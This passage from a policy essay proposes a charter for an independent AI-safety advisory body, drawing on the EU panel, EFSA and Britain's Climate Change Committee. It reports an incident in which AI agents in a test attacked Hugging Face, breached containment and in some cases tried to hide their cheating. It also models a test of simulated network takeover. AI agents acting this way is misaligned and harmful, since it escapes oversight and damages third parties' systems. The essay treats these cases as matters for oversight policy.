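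No public body can match the highest salaries in the industry. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* cites reports that Meta offered one researcher €190 million, more than the annual budget of AISI, CAISI or the AI Office. A government can still pay enough to attract people who would accept less money to do this work, but it also has to employ enough staff to support them. In June 2026, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

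The source of the money matters as well as the amount. Until 2002 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting standards, relied partly on donations from accounting firms and companies. After the Enron scandal, Congress replaced the donations with a compulsory fee on listed companies, which can't stop paying when they dislike a standard. A levy on frontier developers could work the same way. Without one, the safest arrangement is probably a public budget fixed for several years, since a minister who sets the budget annually can cut it after a report they dislike.

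### Publication and dissent

The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions "without undue delay", except where this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is broad enough to cover a finding that would embarrass the Commission in trade talks with Washington. Members who reveal confidential information can lose their seats, and the regulation makes no exception for members who believe officials are hiding a danger. The panel itself should decide what to remove from its opinions before publication, and should disclose that it has removed something.

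Confidentiality also affects what members can see. In *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, written for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak argued that trade secrets should not restrict the panel's access to information, because members already have a duty of professional secrecy. The Commission kept the restriction, but Shrishak seems to be right, since an expert can read a trade secret without publishing it.

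The regulation has no rule on dissent, although the panel could write one. It allows a silence procedure, in which a text normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. This makes sense because an alert needs 31 votes from the 60 members, which would be 78% of the replies if only 40 replied. But silence can mean agreement or an unread email, so a published vote should distinguish between the two.

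The rule is clearer at EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, whose panels must by law record minority opinions. In 2009 two of its scientists disagreed with a joint opinion on antibiotic-resistance genes in genetically modified plants. They were less confident than the majority that the genes would do no harm, and EFSA published their reasons with the opinion. Ministers need to know about such splits, because a vote of 31 to 29 to issue a warning about an AI model may deserve a different response from a vote of 58 to 2.

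### A duty to answer

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to obtain the Climate Change Committee's advice before setting a carbon budget, a legal limit on the country's emissions over five years. If they set a different limit from the one the committee recommended, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress by the end of each June, and the government must respond by 15 October.

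Ministers set each of the first six carbon budgets at the level the committee recommended, but they have been much slower to adopt policies that would meet those budgets. In July 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the emission cuts that Britain needed for its 2030 target. The duty to respond made it awkward for ministers to reject a recommended budget, but it couldn't force them to carry out the measures needed to meet it, such as insulating houses.

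A similar duty for AI would require ministers to respond to warnings, whereas the EU's rules still allow the AI Office to close an alert without responding. But the climate timetable, which gives the government three and a half months to answer a progress report, would be far too slow, because a warning about an unreleased model needs a reply before the release. Unless a law required it, developers would also have to agree to give reasons for their release decisions.

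### Notice before a study starts

During the glyphosate dispute, critics objected that EFSA relied on unpublished studies from manufacturers. One worry is that a company can commission several studies and submit only the one it likes. The EU responded in 2019 with a transparency law, Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021.

Companies must now notify EFSA of any study they commission to support an application, including its title, scope, laboratory and planned dates, and the laboratory must notify EFSA too. If a company leaves out a study it told EFSA about, or submits one it didn't, the application is invalid unless the company has a good reason. The company can reapply with the missing study, but EFSA delays the assessment by six months. EFSA can therefore notice that a result is missing without knowing what it was. The law also requires EFSA to publish the studies behind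 an application early and invite comments, so outsiders can point out other relevant evidence.

AI evaluations are even easier to repeat until the result is favourable. A model that completes a simulated network attack half the time has a 17% chance of succeeding three times or fewer in a set of ten attempts. If the developer runs five sets and reports only the lowest score, the chance of reporting three or fewer successes rises to 61%, and the report would be misleading even though every attempt was genuine.

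An equivalent rule would require developers to tell the advisory body about an evaluation before running it. They would state the model version, the task, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Afterwards they would report the result or explain why there isn't one.

The food law doesn't transfer perfectly to AI. A toxicology study can take years, while developers run automated tests constantly during training, and a notice about each one would help nobody. The rule should therefore cover only the final evaluations a developer intends to rely on when deciding whether to release a model. Developers could still practise in private, so the body should keep some test tasks secret.

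EFSA can also refuse to process an application. An advisory body without statutory powers doesn't receive applications, but it can disregard tests that the developer didn't notify it of and publish a list of the missing results. Developers that want the body's good opinion would care about this, but others would ignore it until a law required them to give notice.

### Speed

The EU panel had a slow start. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before its own investigative powers took effect. Applications closed in September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), but the European Commission didn't appoint the members until 1 June 2026, ten months after it had planned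 to start relying on their alerts.

The panel's first response to an emergency was better. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 9 October, panel members held a special meeting with the European Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen. They discussed this kind of loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that help to build their successors. They then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

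The EU panel's questions had legal force, but they came roughly three months after the attack. OpenAI did not have to answer the UN panel, which published a brief on the attack in September, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, before the EU panel had met to discuss it. The UN's experts reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some had tried to hide their cheating.

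An advisory body can save time by doing the paperwork before an emergency. Hungary has proposed an EU team of independent evaluators who have already passed security checks, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. A 60-member body that needs 31 votes to act shouldn't be the first to respond to an incident. A few members on duty could issue a provisional warning, which the full body could later confirm or withdraw.

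### A model charter

The charter below combines these examples with remedies for their failures. No existing body uses all of it. It would suit a national body of 12 members that cannot compel evidence and tests models by agreement. The limits on removing members and the minister's duty to reply should be set in law, because a minister could withdraw a promise. Developers would accept the rules on evidence by signing an agreement.

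| Subject | Rule | Example or failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The body estimates the risks of frontier models. Ministers decide which risks to accept, and publish a risk-assessment policy before testing starts. | Southwood's working party on BSE, which mixed the two |
| Appointment | An independent committee selects members on merit. Terms last four years, and three members' terms end each year. | EU panel, whose terms all end together |
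| Removal | A minister may remove a member only for misconduct, a serious conflict or long absence, after an independent reviewer confirms the facts and publishes reasons. | David Nutt and the US vaccine advisers |
| Interests | Members have no job, contract or shares with a developer. For two years after leaving one, they may advise on its models but not vote. | EU panel, which has no waiting period |
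| Money | Parliament fixes the budget for five years. Members receive the same pay for work they start themselves. | EU panel, which pays only for requested work |
| Inquiries | Any three members can start one. | EU panel and the EU's ethics advisers |
| Evidence | Developers give notice of their final evaluations. The body keeps a public register of its requests and any refusals. | EU food transparency law |
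| Publication | The body controls the text. Developers get 30 days to correct errors and ask it to remove trade secrets or instructions for attackers. If the release comes sooner, the body publishes a summary that day. | METR's report on GPT-5, which OpenAI had to approve |
| Dissent | The body publishes its votes and any minority opinions. | EFSA |
| Reply | The minister answers an urgent warning within 7 days and other reports within 30, with reasons for rejecting any advice. | Climate Change Committee |
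| Speed | Three security-cleared members are always on duty, and can issue a provisional warning within 24 hours. | EU panel's special meeting, months after the attack |

### A disputed test, day by day

Suppose a developer gives the body an unreleased model and plans to launch it on day 40. The body tests whether the model can complete a simulated takeover of a company network. Under a cautious policy chosen by ministers, the body must issue a warning if the upper end of the 95% interval for the model's success rate reaches 50%.

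| Day | Who acts | What they do | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Supplies the model without safeguards, and gives notice of its own final evaluations | Nothing |
| 10 | Testers | Record 4 takeovers in 10 attempts, and send the developer the full records | Nothing |
| 11 | Duty members | Send the minister and the developer a provisional warning | Nothing |
| 14 | Developer | Objects that the testers' software gave the model hints, and reports 2 takeovers in 20 attempts of its own | Nothing |
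| 17 | Testers and developer | Agree on a new test without the hints. If they can't agree, the testers choose one and record the objection | Nothing |
| 25 | A second team of testers | Records 14 takeovers in 40 attempts | Nothing |
| 28 | All 12 members | Confirm the warning by 9 votes to 3, and send it to the minister and the developer with the draft report | Nothing |
| 35 | Minister | Replies to the warning, with reasons for accepting or rejecting it | Nothing until launch |
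| 40 | Developer and body | The developer launches the model, restricts it or delays it | On launch, the body's summary, the votes, the minority opinion, the developer's objection, the minister's reply and the register entry |
| 58 | Body | Completes the report after the developer's 30 days | The full report, with a note of what kinds of material the body removed |

The body publishes nothing before launch because the developer hasn't announced the model. If the model were already putting the public in danger, for example by attacking outside networks during a test, the body would publish its warning at once.

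On day 10 the interval runs from about 12% to 74%, so the policy requires a warning even though the test is small. The developer's own 20 attempts give an interval of about 1% to 32%. The body first checks that the developer gave notice of those attempts and hasn't left out others. If the two set-ups were equally difficult, chance alone would produce a difference in results at least this large about 14% of the time. The testers can't conclude that the hints caused the difference, so running a new test is more useful than arguing about the old ones.

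The new test gives a success rate of 35%, with an interval from about 21% to 52%. The upper end is only just above the limit, and would have been 49% with one fewer success. The summary should include this. The three dissenting members might write that the true rate is probably closer to a third, and that nobody was defending the practice network. The minister might reply that the risk is justified because the model would help companies find flaws in their own networks. That would be a legitimate decision, and voters would know that the minister had made it.

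The developer can still launch the model to everyone on day 40. If it launches on day 20 instead, the body publishes the provisional warning that day, with the developer's objection. If the developer refuses the second test, the body publishes the first result with its wide interval and records the refusal in the register. If a foreign government orders the developer to stop cooperating, the body records the order in the register once that government has confirmed it.
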